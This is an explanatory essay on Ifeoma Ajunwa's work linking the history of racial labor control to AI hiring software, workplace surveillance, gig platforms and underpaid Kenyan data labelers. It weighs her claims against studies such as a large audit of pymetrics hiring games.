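# Ifeoma Ajunwa on Race, Labor and the Future of Work under AI

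## How does Ajunwa connect AI at work to the history of racial labor control?

Ifeoma Ajunwa is a legal scholar and sociologist at Emory University who studies how employers use artificial intelligence to hire and manage people. She argues that this software can perpetuate racial inequality while appearing objective, and that it is part of a long American history of controlling the labor of Black workers and other workers of color. Ajunwa has a doctorate in sociology from Columbia and a master's degree in law from Yale. She taught at Cornell and the University of North Carolina before moving to Emory in 2023. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, where she is a faculty associate, lists her as founding director of Emory's AI and Future of Work Program. Her main writings on race and AI at work are the handbook chapter "Race, Labor, and the Future of Work," posted in 2020, the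 book *The Quantified Worker* (2023), and essays in the *Georgetown Law Journal* (2024) and the *Yale Law Journal Forum* (2025).

Ajunwa came to the subject indirectly, through dissertation interviews with people who had left prison and were looking for work. They kept telling her that they hated computers. At first she put this down to their years away from the internet, she recalled in Reimagining the Internet's *What's the answer when workplace surveillance creeps into the home?*, a podcast interview. When she questioned them further, she heard that managers at shops and fast-food restaurants were sending applicants to an online form. Employers had set the software behind it to reject anyone who had a gap in employment or ticked the box for a conviction, and the applicants heard nothing back.

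Automated hiring systems are software that sorts, scores or rejects job applicants, either before a human decides or in place of a human decision. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, discipline or dismiss workers. Employers now use automated systems from recruiting to termination, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, Algorithmic Management, and Labor Law* (2024), a chapter in a handbook on the law of work.

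The most relevant American law here is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Workers can bring two kinds of claim under it. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, as when a manager throws out applications from Black candidates because they are Black. Disparate impact requires no proof of intent and covers practices that look neutral but harm a protected group without being justified by the job. For example, a warehouse's policy of rejecting everyone who has spent a year out of work can be unlawful if it excludes far more Black applicants than white ones and the work does not require it.

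### The handbook chapter: each gain meets a new restraint

The legal scholar Michael Green reviewed Ajunwa's chapter "Race, Labor, and the Future of Work" in 2021 for Jotwell, an online journal where academics recommend recent work. In his summary, Ajunwa's history runs from slavery to the Jim Crow codes, then to rising incarceration, legal restrictions on immigrant workers, and the present lack of educational and professional opportunities. Much of the legal detail connecting these steps comes from Ajunwa's later essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Afrofuturism, and Economic Justice* (2024), which discusses some of the same history.

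Ajunwa begins with slavery because it was a labor system as well as a racial order. She points to wide agreement that it did much to build the national economy. The Constitution barred Congress from outlawing the Atlantic slave trade for twenty years. The Thirteenth Amendment later freed enslaved people but kept "involuntary servitude" lawful as a punishment for crime. Ajunwa emphasizes this exception because it wrote forced convict labor into the Constitution alongside emancipation. The Fourteenth Amendment promised equal protection of the laws, but the Supreme Court read that promise as a limit on governments, so it did not bind private employers.

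Jim Crow, the segregation by law and custom that followed, shut Black workers out of much of the labor market, and Congress passed the 1964 Act to let them in. Incarceration is the next step in the sequence, though it has roots in the Thirteenth Amendment's exception for punishment of crime. Ajunwa's *Bibliography* (2023) for the book lists Douglas Blackmon's *Slavery by Another Name*, a history of the re-enslavement of Black Americans between the Civil War and the Second World War. A prison record also hurts people's job prospects after release, and the effect differs by race. Ajunwa's 2024 essay cites the sociologist Devah Pager, who found in 2003 that white applicants with a criminal record got more callbacks than Black applicants without one.

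The history includes immigrant workers because the law restricts where and how they may work. Green reports that the chapter groups undocumented immigrants and guest workers with prisoners, as precarious workers who tend to be people of color and who need more protection than they have. A guest worker whose right to stay depends on a job can't easily complain about it. The last part of the history is unequal access to schooling and the professions. The 2024 essay adds the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against Harvard, which severely curtailed affirmative action in university admissions, a change Ajunwa calls a retrenchment.

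According to Green, any improvement in conditions for workers of color has been met with newer ways to suppress their opportunities and economic benefits. Emancipation was followed by convict labor and Jim Crow, and the 1964 Act was followed by mass imprisonment. AI at work is the latest episode in this pattern.

Racial inequality has plainly outlasted the 1964 Act, but its persistence doesn't show that earlier gains were reversed. Ajunwa cites median wealth in 2019 of $184,000 for white families and $23,000 for Black families, and recent median weekly earnings of $1,085 for white full-time workers and $878 for Black ones. Some of the essay's own material, however, is evidence against a strict cycle of gains and reversals. One source she cites gives a 2022 poverty rate of 14.9% for Black adults under 65, numerically a historic low, and she says in a footnote that she does not deny notable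 improvements since slavery and legal segregation ended. The pattern also fits some steps better than others. Southern legislatures wrote Jim Crow laws to undo what Black citizens had won. Restrictions on guest workers are much harder to read as a response to any particular advance, and hiring software is harder still, since many employers bought it to save money and some bought it to reduce bias. For AI, the claim is defensible if it is about effects, because a new tool can undo a legal gain without anyone intending it to.

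The chapter's publication history is unclear. Ajunwa's bibliography dates it to 2022 and gives page numbers, but her 2024 essay cites it as forthcoming. A March 2025 library catalogue record for *The Oxford Handbook of Race and Law in the United States*, edited by Devon Carbado, Emily Houh and Khiara Bridges, describes the volume as in development and lists five chapters, none of them Ajunwa's, though that list may be out of date. Readers have mostly known the chapter as a manuscript on SSRN, a repository for working papers.

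### From Taylor's clipboard to the quantified worker

*The Quantified Worker* traces a different history, that of management techniques, starting with Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who developed scientific management in the decades around 1900. Taylor wanted managers to watch each task closely on the factory floor and break it into steps so standard that they could teach any worker to do it efficiently. He also wanted to stop what he called soldiering, when workers look busy while doing the minimum. But Ajunwa told Reimagining the Internet that Taylor focused on the task, not the person performing it.

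Henry Ford extended workplace surveillance to workers' personal lives. His company's Sociological Department sent investigators into workers' homes to see what they ate and whether they drank, and followed them on their days off to find out whether they gambled. According to Ajunwa, Ford wanted to produce an ideal American as well as an efficient employee.

Her third strand is eugenics, the movement to improve a population by controlling which people have children. She describes a meeting at the insurer MetLife where participants discussed offering workers life insurance as a pretext for medical tests, so that the company could identify and dismiss the unfit. In her view, this movement gave rise to workplace wellness programs, in which employers reward staff for sharing health data and meeting fitness goals. She says in the same interview that life insurance also came out of eugenics, but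 that cannot be right, because British societies were selling life policies in the eighteenth century, long before Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. An employer could still have used insurance to screen out workers whose bodies it considered defective. Ajunwa also attributes today's programs to the fact that American employers pay for their workers' health care, which gives them a financial reason to watch their workers' health. They would have that incentive even if eugenics had never existed.

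Ajunwa calls today's stage worker quantification, the reduction of workers to data about their output, health, personality and behavior. Employers count keystrokes and emails, take screenshots at set intervals, and collect sleep and exercise data from wristbands. In *Ifeoma Ajunwa on the Quantified Worker*, an interview with Hendrix (2023), she gave two reasons for the change. One is technology. Taylor had a clipboard and a pen and could not follow anyone home, whereas a phone app can track a worker at any hour. She gives equal weight to ideology, the belief that work has no proper boundary and may follow people home and on vacation. In her account, American law did little to stop either because it has favored employers more than European law has and sets almost no federal limit on surveillance at work.

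In *The Quantified Worker*, Ajunwa describes counting workers as an old practice, citing the valuation of Roman slaves and the tallies of cotton that enslaved Africans picked in the Americas. She considers the degree of counting new, along with the use of machine learning to turn the counts into decisions about risk and profit, often with no regard for the worker as a whole person.

Managers were measuring people, and not only their tasks, long before AI. Slaveholders priced people by appearance and fertility as well as by the labor they could perform, and Ford's investigators went into workers' homes a century ago. The claim that AI surveillance is new holds up best on cost. Ford had to pay an investigator for every visit, and somebody had to read the report. An employer with the right software can watch the entire workforce all the time and let the program act on what it records.

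### Descent, function and burden

The chapter is about race and who may work on what terms. The history from Taylor to the wristband is about management, and much of it could be told without mentioning race. Connecting the two requires evidence that modern management has roots in slavery, serves the same function as management under slavery, or burdens the same people. These are separate claims. The first needs records of somebody borrowing a method, the second needs a close comparison of what the practices do, and the third needs figures on who loses.

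The most useful work on whether modern labor control descends from slavery comes from historians of plantation management. Meredith Whittaker, a scholar of the technology industry, draws on it in *Origin Stories*, an essay on Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English mathematician who designed mechanical computers. She uses the historian Caitlin Rosenthal's *Accounting for Slavery* (2018) to show that plantation management guides circulated among British capitalists, and that printed account books and manuals for planters often sat alongside literature on industrial management. The owners of West Indian plantations, which were large and closely supervised, developed centralized surveillance, division of labor and strict control of pace before factories used them at the same scale. Babbage published his own book on factories in 1832, a year before Britain moved to abolish West Indian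 slavery and long before Frederick Taylor developed scientific management. In it he told owners to record how many workers a task needed, how fast each one worked and how much each produced, all of which planters also recorded.

This is good evidence that British industrialists had access to plantation methods, but weaker evidence that Babbage took his ideas from them. The sources Whittaker can document for his machines are Adam Smith on the division of labor, the punch cards of the Jacquard loom, and the French engineer Gaspard de Prony. De Prony had split the work of computing mathematical tables among three ranks of people, with sixty to eighty clerks at the bottom, many of them hairdressers who had lost their aristocratic clients in the Revolution. Babbage designed his first engine to replace those clerks. He left little writing on slavery beyond a statement that he abhorred it and a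 note citing testimony about the slave trade. Whittaker allows for this gap in the evidence when she writes that he rearticulated plantation techniques "knowingly or not." She also argues that slavery has been almost entirely erased from histories of business, so the absence of a link in the standard accounts proves little. That is a fair reason to keep searching the archives, but the link to Babbage remains undocumented, and her essay does not trace plantation record-keeping to any particular hiring platform of the 2020s.

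The case for a shared function is stronger. Whittaker cites *Dark Matters* (2015), in which the sociologist Simone Browne shows how slaveholders used written routines and records to manage "every moment of enslaved life." Record keeping let an absentee owner run an estate from overseas and treat its violence as someone else's doing. Algorithmic management also separates the person who sets a target from the person who suffers for missing it. Ajunwa gives the example of a warehouse worker who learns by text message that she has been fired for missing a quota.

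Whittaker herself limits the comparison, warning that there is "no easy equivalence" between plantation slavery, which owners enforced by terror and which treated Black people as commodities, and the industrial methods that drew on it. Both systems measured and ranked people, but free workers could leave, at least in law, and the idea of free labor took its meaning from the contrast with Black bondage. Ajunwa sometimes pushes the comparison further than this. In the 2024 essay, she uses the term "virtual slavery" for arrangements such as a film studio paying an extra a few hundred dollars to scan their body and then reusing the image indefinitely. She presents the term partly as a question, and such deals do raise real problems of consent and pay, but the example doesn't justify calling them slavery.

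Two studies give figures on the burden on the same groups, but they cover jobs and displacement, not who gets rejected by hiring software or watched by a productivity app. Moradi, in *Race, Ethnicity, and the Future of Work*, compared automation with the racial makeup of occupations and found that nonwhite and immigrant workers shifted into low-wage work throughout American industrialization. *Race and the Work of the Future*, from National Fund for Workforce Solutions, finds that a white worker is roughly one and a half times as likely as a worker of color to have a good job, and that automation threatens white workers' jobs far less. Both studies also rest on an older picture of automation. Moradi starts from a 2013 estimate that 47% of American jobs were at risk of computerization, which predates the AI systems that now write code and draft documents. Ajunwa says that most workers, of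 every race, are now under surveillance. In her 2024 essay, she argues that the harms are concentrated among Black workers but not exclusive to them, a claim that only evidence about particular tools can settle.

Of the three claims, burden is also the one that matters in court. A plaintiff who alleges disparate impact under Title VII has to show that a practice falls harder on a protected group, but does not have to show where the practice came from. Proof that hiring platforms did not derive from plantation ledgers would therefore not weaken the claim. Nor could the history of slavery sustain a claim of racial disparate impact if the software rejected Black and white applicants at the same rate. The history can, however, explain why Ajunwa distrusts apparent neutrality.

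### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers mostly praised *The Quantified Worker*, and several singled out its historical research. Cambridge University Press quotes a handful of them on its page for the book, though the publisher chose which to include. W. Kramer, in the library journal *Choice*, called it well researched and liked its use of Taylorism as context. Antonio Aloisi, in the *International Labour Review*, admired its old documents, legal sources and concrete proposals for reform. Marco Biasi, in the *European Journal of Social Security*, found it insightful and "maybe a little pessimistic."

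Kumar (2024) gives a fuller assessment in *Ajunwa's The Quantified Worker*, published in the journal *Surveillance & Society*. He counts Ajunwa's treatment of race, law and workplace surveillance as a major contribution and reads it as an extension of Browne's work. He notes that Ajunwa objects to large-scale data collection only where it encroaches on the rights of workers and minorities, a position he finds fresh. He contrasts it with the view of Karen Levy, who studies the electronic monitoring of truckers and, as he reads her, regards almost all AI technology as dangerous. Kumar does not test whether workplace surveillance descends from slavery.

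Kumar mainly doubts Ajunwa's remedies. She expects legislatures, companies and courts to adopt new protections for workers, but he answers that these institutions have persistently lacked the political will to protect weaker groups. Unlike Biasi, who found her too gloomy about the workplace, Kumar thinks she is too hopeful about the state. His objection is more awkward for Ajunwa than Biasi's because her own chapter supports it. If every earlier gain for workers of color met with a new means of suppression, she needs a reason to expect the next legal protections to fare better.

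## How can hiring software reproduce racial inequality?

Ajunwa (2020) observes in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* that employers often automate hiring to remove biased managers from the decision. But the software can repeat the managers' bias, apply it to far more people and make it harder to detect. Ajunwa blames existing law for what hiring software does, which is one reason she repeatedly calls for new law.

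Ajunwa opens with the example of Amazon, whose engineers in Edinburgh built 500 computer models to search past candidates' résumés for about 50,000 key terms. Within a year they noticed that the system favored men. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and screened out graduates of two women's colleges, probably because men had written most of the résumés in its training data. Amazon dropped the project.

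A prejudiced manager can reject only the applicants he or she reviews, but one program can screen applicants for a whole company, or for every company that buys it. Software can also help an employer hide deliberate discrimination. The employer picks data or criteria that will exclude the unwanted group and then points to the neutral-looking result, a practice Ajunwa calls "data-laundering."

### Why Ajunwa calls it a legal problem

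Ajunwa's central claim is that bias enters hiring largely because American law defers to employers, so a bad criterion is often lawful before anyone turns it into code. She therefore thinks the common response to a case like Amazon's, asking engineers for a better model, puts the fault in the wrong place. Every state except Montana lets employers dismiss people for a good reason, a bad reason or no reason. Ajunwa also cites the legal scholar Wendy Parker, who studied 659 cases of alleged racial discrimination at work and concluded that judges tend to assume such claims have no merit.

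Ajunwa worries most about the criterion of "cultural fit," meaning how well a candidate would adapt to an organization's values and habits. In a 2016 survey by the recruiting company Jobvite, 60% of recruiters gave it the highest importance, compared with 19% for grades. Many recruiters judge it by gut feeling, which leaves them free to prefer people like themselves.

Courts have rarely objected. In *Natay v. Murray School District* (2005), the plaintiff was the only Native American among 47 newly hired provisional teachers. Her principal told her she was "geographically, racially, culturally, and socially out of place," and hers was the only contract the district did not renew. A federal appeals court still sided with the district, because the superintendent had made the final decision and she could not show that he had a racial motive. The case did not involve software, but Ajunwa worries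 that a program will treat an idea this vague as a strict rule and apply it to everyone.

The argument is a good explanation of why an employer can use a poor criterion for years without having to defend it. It is a weaker explanation of what happened at Amazon, where the problem came from the training data and nobody had asked the system to look for fit. An applicant harmed by a vague criterion can also still bring a disparate impact claim, so the law does not entirely favor the employer.

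### One applicant's path through the system

Denise, a hypothetical Black woman, is applying online for a sales job. She has the experience, but she spent a year out of work and lives a long bus ride from the office.

Before anyone applies, an employer has to decide how to define a good worker. It might choose high sales, long service or good reviews from supervisors. Ajunwa draws on the scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who argue that this choice determines what a data-mining system will find. If supervisors have rated white staff more generously, a model built on their reviews will count that favoritism as better performance.

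The vendor then trains the model on the employer's current employees. Ajunwa gives the hypothetical example of a company that submits the résumés of its ten best performers, all men who listed rock climbing as a hobby, and ends up with a model that prefers male rock climbers. In a similar real case, a client of the employment lawyer Mark Girouard audited a résumé-screening tool and found that it treated being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school as the two best predictors of performance. The client decided not to use the tool.

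Denise's race can affect the model's output even if nobody enters it, because other data can act as a proxy. A proxy is a neutral-looking fact that carries information about a protected trait. Criminal records are a proxy for race because the United States imprisons Black people at a much higher rate. Questions about commuting time count against people from neighborhoods with poor transport. Zip codes can also be a proxy for race in a segregated city, and in a 2019 settlement Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from using them to target job ads. Ajunwa discusses filters for employment gaps mainly as a burden on women who leave work to care for relatives, but the same kind of filter had also shut out the former prisoners she interviewed for her dissertation.

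If Denise gets past the form, she may face a recorded video interview. *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (Ajunwa, 2021) describes HireVue, a vendor that claimed to capture over a million data elements a minute and scored candidates on word choice, tone and facial movement. Developers have trained many such systems mostly on white men, so the software may misread other people's voices and expressions. The evidence for this step is indirect, because researchers have shown that face-analysis software makes more errors on women with darker skin, but that doesn't establish that video interviews reject more Black applicants. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analyzing faces, though it still analyzed speech.

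Denise gets no reason for her rejection. The vendor can refuse to explain its model by calling it a trade secret. The employer may have kept no record of the applicants its software rejected, or of those who gave up halfway through the form. Without those records, she cannot compare rejection rates by race, as a disparate impact claim requires.

Each step is plausible, but few of Ajunwa's best-documented examples concern race. Amazon's tool disfavored women. Kyle Behm, a student with bipolar disorder, brought a disability case after personality tests repeatedly shut him out of minimum-wage jobs. The 2021 article opens with the stories of a mother with limited hours and a 53-year-old man who could not find his graduation year in a drop-down menu. Her clearest racial example is Facebook's "Ethnic Affinities" feature, which required an advertiser to choose whom to exclude. Much of the argument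 about race rested on inference until researchers obtained a vendor's records.

### Cloned staff and stored rejections

Vendors were fairly open about copying the existing workforce. In *Platforms at Work*, Ajunwa and Greene (2019) collected 135 texts from the trade press, popular press and corporate archives to trace how companies developed and sold hiring platforms between 1990 and 2006. They studied the language of these texts and used affordance critique to examine what the platforms' design allowed managers to do. The platforms captured applicants' details in standard fields that managers could easily move around an organization. Ajunwa and Greene concluded that the platforms led managers to see workers as "fungible human capital," available on demand and easy to swap between tasks.

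Ajunwa quotes instruction manuals in which Unicru, an early vendor of hiring software, urged customers to "clone your best people" by finding the employees with the highest sales in their records. An employer whose top sellers are mostly white, perhaps because it gave white staff the best territories, would copy that history along with any talent. The study is good evidence of what vendors promised and how they thought about workers, but it cannot show whom the platforms rejected.

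Ajunwa also worries about how hiring platforms use applicants' data after a rejection. She imagines John, who applies to a large corporation through its hiring platform and is rejected. The platform keeps his profile, and when he applies for a different job years later, it uses the old data to reject him again. He may have earned a new credential since first applying, but he has no chance to present it. No law stops the platform from selling the profile, so another employer could reject him on the same data. Ajunwa calls this "algorithmic blackballing" and fears that it could create a permanently excluded class of applicants. She doesn't estimate how many real applicants this happens to.

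### The four-fifths rule and four million applications

American regulators have a rough test for adverse impact, a gap in selection rates between groups that can start an investigation. They divide a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. A result below four-fifths counts as evidence of adverse impact if the gap is also too large to put down to chance.

The result depends on what the tester counts together, as two invented jobs show:

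| | White applicants who advance | Black applicants who advance | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job B | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Job A fails the test for Black applicants, and job B fails it for white applicants. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The usual statistic divides the difference in rates, 0.20, by the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 × (1/100 + 1/100), which gives about 2.8, above the threshold of 1.96. But the gaps disappear if the vendor reports both jobs together.

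Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a milder version of this in real data. Their records come from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning. The records cover 3.4 million people who sent 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all jobs, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Black rate is 0.90 of the white rate, a comfortable pass. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled jobs in the same way and reported no cause for concern.

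Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, as the federal guidelines intend, and corrected for the false positives expected from running hundreds of tests. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of 772 positions, against Asian applicants in 47 of 883, and against white applicants in 4 of 877. Because some of the affected positions were popular, 25.87% of Black applicants' applications and 14.74% of Asian applicants' went to a position with adverse impact on their own group. Adverse impact against Black applicants occurred in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions but only 3.1% of sales positions.

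For each client, pymetrics took at least 50 current employees in the role, chosen by the employer, and trained a model to tell their gameplay from that of random people in its database. An applicant's score therefore measured resemblance to existing staff, which bears directly on the "clone" argument. Bommasani and colleagues describe these employees as current, not as successful, so the models may have copied ordinary workers as readily as the best ones. The researchers also cannot show that copying caused the racial gaps, because their data cover the applicants but not the race of the employees each model was trained on. A useful next study would check whether employers with whiter staff produced larger gaps.

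The result counts more against technical fixes than against Ajunwa's argument. The games involved no names, addresses or résumés, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before releasing it. Outside researchers funded by the company had inspected seven of the models and confirmed that it had taken this step. Gaps still appeared once the models were in use. But the result also undercuts one of Ajunwa's suggestions. In 2021 she cited research proposing that employers replace standardized tests with video games to reduce discrimination, and pymetrics was selling something very similar.

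The software also disadvantaged Asian applicants. If it had recommended Asian and Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group in each failing position, another 29,320 applications from Asian applicants and 11,513 from Black applicants would have gone forward. The Asian total is larger because Asian applicants sent about five times as many applications. As a share of each group's applications, the loss was about twice as large for Black applicants (7.45%) as for Asian applicants (3.75%). This fits Ajunwa's later statement that the harms are concentrated among Black workers but not exclusive to them.

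The evidence on Asian applicants fits less well with a history that runs from slavery through Jim Crow. Many of these applicants may never have lived in the United States, since the applicant pool was global and India was the second most common country of residence. A model that favors applicants who resemble current staff can harm any group whose members play the games differently, whatever that group's history. For this vendor, the evidence supports the mechanism Ajunwa describes better than it supports the history she traces it to.

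The same records allow a partial test of algorithmic blackballing. pymetrics stored each person's gameplay and reused it for any application in the next 330 days, much as in John's story, though with a time limit. Among people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% from all four, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. Among those who applied to exactly ten, it rejected 4% from all ten, or about 21 of 522 people. Bommasani and colleagues then had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. This is strong evidence against anyone being permanently excluded at this vendor, though not against a long and discouraging search. Under a more realistic pattern of applications, people would have needed 25 attempts to be nearly sure of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.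 These figures combine applicants of all races, so they do not show whether repeated rejection affects Black applicants more.

Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect they undercounted the harm. They could not check whether the games predicted good work, and an employer that proved the games did might have a legal defense. They also did not see final hiring decisions, but few managers would have gone back to the rejected applicants when positions averaged more than 2,400 applications each.

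### Are human recruiters any better?

People discriminate too, and defenders of hiring software say critics rarely ask how employers would choose without it. Ajunwa presents this view fairly. She describes a *Harvard Business Review* article by Alex Miller, which cites a screening algorithm that favored "nontraditional" candidates far more than human screeners did. She also cites the legal scholar Stephanie Bornstein, who argues that well-designed algorithms can suppress the stereotypes that influence human judgment.

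Field experiments confirm that human recruiters discriminate too. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. They found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, as Bommasani and colleagues report. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 10.6% of pymetrics positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. Kline and his colleagues compared otherwise equivalent applicants, so their gap reflects a response to the name, while the pymetrics gap could also reflect real differences in how groups of applicants played the games. Some of the 108 companies probably also used screening software, so the 7% may not reflect human decisions alone.

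Direct comparisons of people and hiring software have had mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which employers who followed an algorithm's advice found better or less conventional candidates. They also cite a 2024 study of one large company in which people who used algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people judging alone. More recent evidence is limited. SocialTalent's *When You Can’t Explain a Rejection, You Own the Risk*, a company blog post, reports that Xuechunzi Bai of the University of Chicago found more bias in AI models than in human hiring decisions, and more in newer models than in older ones. Bai used fictional demographic groups, so the experiment shows how readily models form stereotypes but doesn't measure their treatment of Black applicants.

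Ajunwa argues that the law can address hiring software before researchers settle whether it is less biased than people. She considers that a question for social scientists, who would need long-term studies in several industries to answer it. Even a tool that improves on human judgment, she argues, needs oversight when it controls access to a livelihood. She also calls the comparison between software and people a false binary, because people choose the training data and the criteria and act on the scores.

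This is a good answer to anyone who wants to exempt software from scrutiny, but it is less useful for deciding how strict the rules should be. If a tool discriminated less than the managers it replaced, a costly rule that applied only to software could push employers back to using managers. Her argument about scale also applies to corrections, since correcting one widely used model would help applicants at every company that uses it.

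The most serious challenge to Ajunwa concerns secrecy. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. A manager can misremember or lie about why an applicant was rejected, but investigators can examine a model's training data and run it again with different inputs. The pymetrics study supports their argument, because nobody could get consistent answers by asking a human recruiter to judge 939 people for 495 jobs. But Kleinberg and his co-authors say these benefits depend on rules requiring firms to keep records and open them to inspection. Bommasani and colleagues had access only because pymetrics agreed, and they worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from granting it.

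## What do monitoring, platform work and AI data work do to workers of color?

Workers who get past hiring software still face automated systems on the job. According to Green's Jotwell review of the handbook chapter, Ajunwa worries about platforms that hire gig workers as contractors, surveillance that adds to the strain of dealing with racial stereotypes, and automation that eliminates jobs held by workers of color, especially women. Plenty of recent evidence shows that these problems exist, but much less shows how they differ by race.

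### Customers as managers

Companies such as Uber and DoorDash classify their drivers as independent contractors, but American laws on the minimum wage, overtime and employment discrimination, including Title VII, mostly protect employees. A Black driver can still sue under an 1866 statute that forbids racial discrimination in contracts, but must prove that the discrimination was intentional, which is hard when an app sets the terms. In 2020, California voters passed Proposition 22, which gave these drivers a separate legal status. In *The New Racial Wage Code* (2022), the legal scholar Veena Dubal describes it as a third category of worker, with fewer protections than an employee and unpredictable piece pay that software sets for each person. Most earlier scholars had discussed the category without mentioning race, and Dubal set out to show its racial politics.

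Black and white drivers lose the same protections when they are classified as contractors, so the classification is a racial harm only if it affects workers of color more often or more severely. An essay from the LPE Project, a group of scholars who study law and political economy, argues that platforms rely on a core of workers who need gig income to survive, and that race helps determine who ends up in that core. A student who drives for extra money can turn down a bad offer, but someone who drives to pay the rent often can't.

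The best recent evidence on how gig work harms Black workers comes from Jaylexia Clark's *The Power of Racialized Emotions* (2025), which draws on interviews with 44 Black gig workers across the United States. Platforms ask customers to rate workers, sometimes on qualities as subjective as friendliness, and use the ratings to decide who gets which tasks. Because tasks pay different amounts, a prejudiced customer can reduce a worker's income without anyone at the company discriminating. An Uber driver called Tanya told Clark that she is extra kind to openly biased passengers because she could otherwise lose tips or get a complaint on her profile.

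This closely fits Ajunwa's claim about surveillance. Green quotes the chapter as saying that workers of color already have to "manage stereotypes attached to their race." Constant monitoring leaves them fewer moments when they can stop doing this. Some of Clark's interviewees also gave up work to stay safe. John, a DoorDash driver, refuses night deliveries and any deliveries to apartments or certain neighborhoods, because tenants reported a Black driver he knows and the police then harassed that driver. Another driver never wears a hoodie and always carries something with the company's logo. All of Clark's interviewees carried such an item, and Uber charges $12 to $16 for a branded catering bag.

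Clark interviewed only Black workers, so the study can't show how much more of this effort they make than white workers do. Measuring the difference would require ratings and earnings by race for similar trips, and the platforms hold those records. There is even less evidence by race on office software that counts keystrokes or takes screenshots. A useful study would check whether managers discipline Black and white employees differently for the same recorded behavior.

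Recording can also protect a worker. In 2022 a white passenger in Minneapolis shouted racial slurs at a Black Uber driver, kicked his car and then called the police to claim that she was the victim. A video of the incident supported the driver, and prosecutors later charged her with disorderly conduct. Clark reports that Uber disclaimed responsibility, saying it was only a digital intermediary. A worker who controls a recording can use it as evidence, but drivers often have no way to challenge a bad rating.

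### Whose jobs does automation take?

Automation can widen racial inequality without any biased decision. If most of a call center's staff are Black women, an employer that replaces the whole center with software will mainly lay off Black women. Estimates of this effect are out of date. *Race and jobs at risk of being automated* (2021) looked at the risks to Black and Hispanic workers using a 2017 index, so it is about as dated as Moradi's study.

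Ajunwa's later work makes the racial pattern of job losses harder to predict. In *AI and Captured Capital* (2025), she cites a Goldman Sachs projection that AI could automate 18% of jobs worldwide, with a higher risk for white-collar workers such as lawyers than for workers in construction or maintenance. White and Asian Americans hold a disproportionate share of professional jobs, so they could also lose many jobs. But many women of color work in clerical and customer service jobs, which AI can also do.

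She also cites a February 2023 survey by ResumeBuilder.com in which 48% of companies using ChatGPT said it had already replaced workers. ChatGPT had been out for less than three months, so the figure probably reflects enthusiasm as much as layoffs. The survey also doesn't break down the losses by race, and the lack of recent figures on AI layoffs by race is the main gap in the evidence for this part of the chapter. Even if job losses were equal across races, they would hurt Black families more, because the wealth gap leaves them with less to live on while someone looks for another job.

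### The Kenyan workers behind ChatGPT

Ajunwa calls workers in the Global South the "draught horses" of AI, meaning they do essential work that the industry keeps out of sight. Her main example is a group of Kenyans who labeled text for OpenAI through Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company. Language models learn from text collected online, much of it hateful or violent, and early versions tended to repeat such material. The Kenyans read examples of it, including descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture, and marked what was wrong with each. OpenAI used their labels to train its system to recognize similar material and avoid producing it.

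The Kenyan workers who labeled data for OpenAI earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The lowest paid took home $1.32 to $1.44 after tax, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023), which summarized an investigation by *TIME*. Ajunwa's Georgetown essay mistakenly gives the range as daily pay, which makes the wages look several times lower than they were. Her 2025 essay correctly gives an hourly rate and contrasts it with OpenAI's valuation of $80 billion in early 2024.

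Sama called itself an "ethical AI" company and said it had helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty, Tech Newsday reported in *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023). A job at $1.50 an hour can be better than the alternatives in Nairobi and still be a bad deal, particularly if the employer doesn't treat the psychological injuries the work causes.

More recent surveys suggest that these conditions are common. *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* (Du and Okolo, 2025) cites a survey by Oxford's Fairwork project of more than 700 workers on 15 digital labor platforms. None of the platforms did better than the "bare minimum" on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. The paper also cites a 2025 survey of 76 workers in Colombia, Ghana and Kenya by the labor rights group Equidem, which recorded 60 incidents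 of psychological harm, including panic attacks, depression and post-traumatic stress. The sample is too small to estimate how many data workers suffer such harm, but it shows that the problem extends beyond one company in Nairobi.

Subcontracting makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. Du and Okolo describe Kenyan labelers on the platform Remotasks who didn't know that it belonged to Scale AI, a supplier to large technology companies. Workers have responded by organizing and suing. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, found Kenyans still doing underpaid work on AI training, moderation and sex chatbots, and described a Data Labelers Association fighting for better treatment. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, covered a suit against Meta and Sama's Kenyan company. In September 2026 a French union and two Kenyan groups served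 formal notice on the outsourcing company Teleperformance over its Kenyan subsidiary, according to allAfrica's *Une multinationale française mise en accusation par plusieurs associations* (2026).

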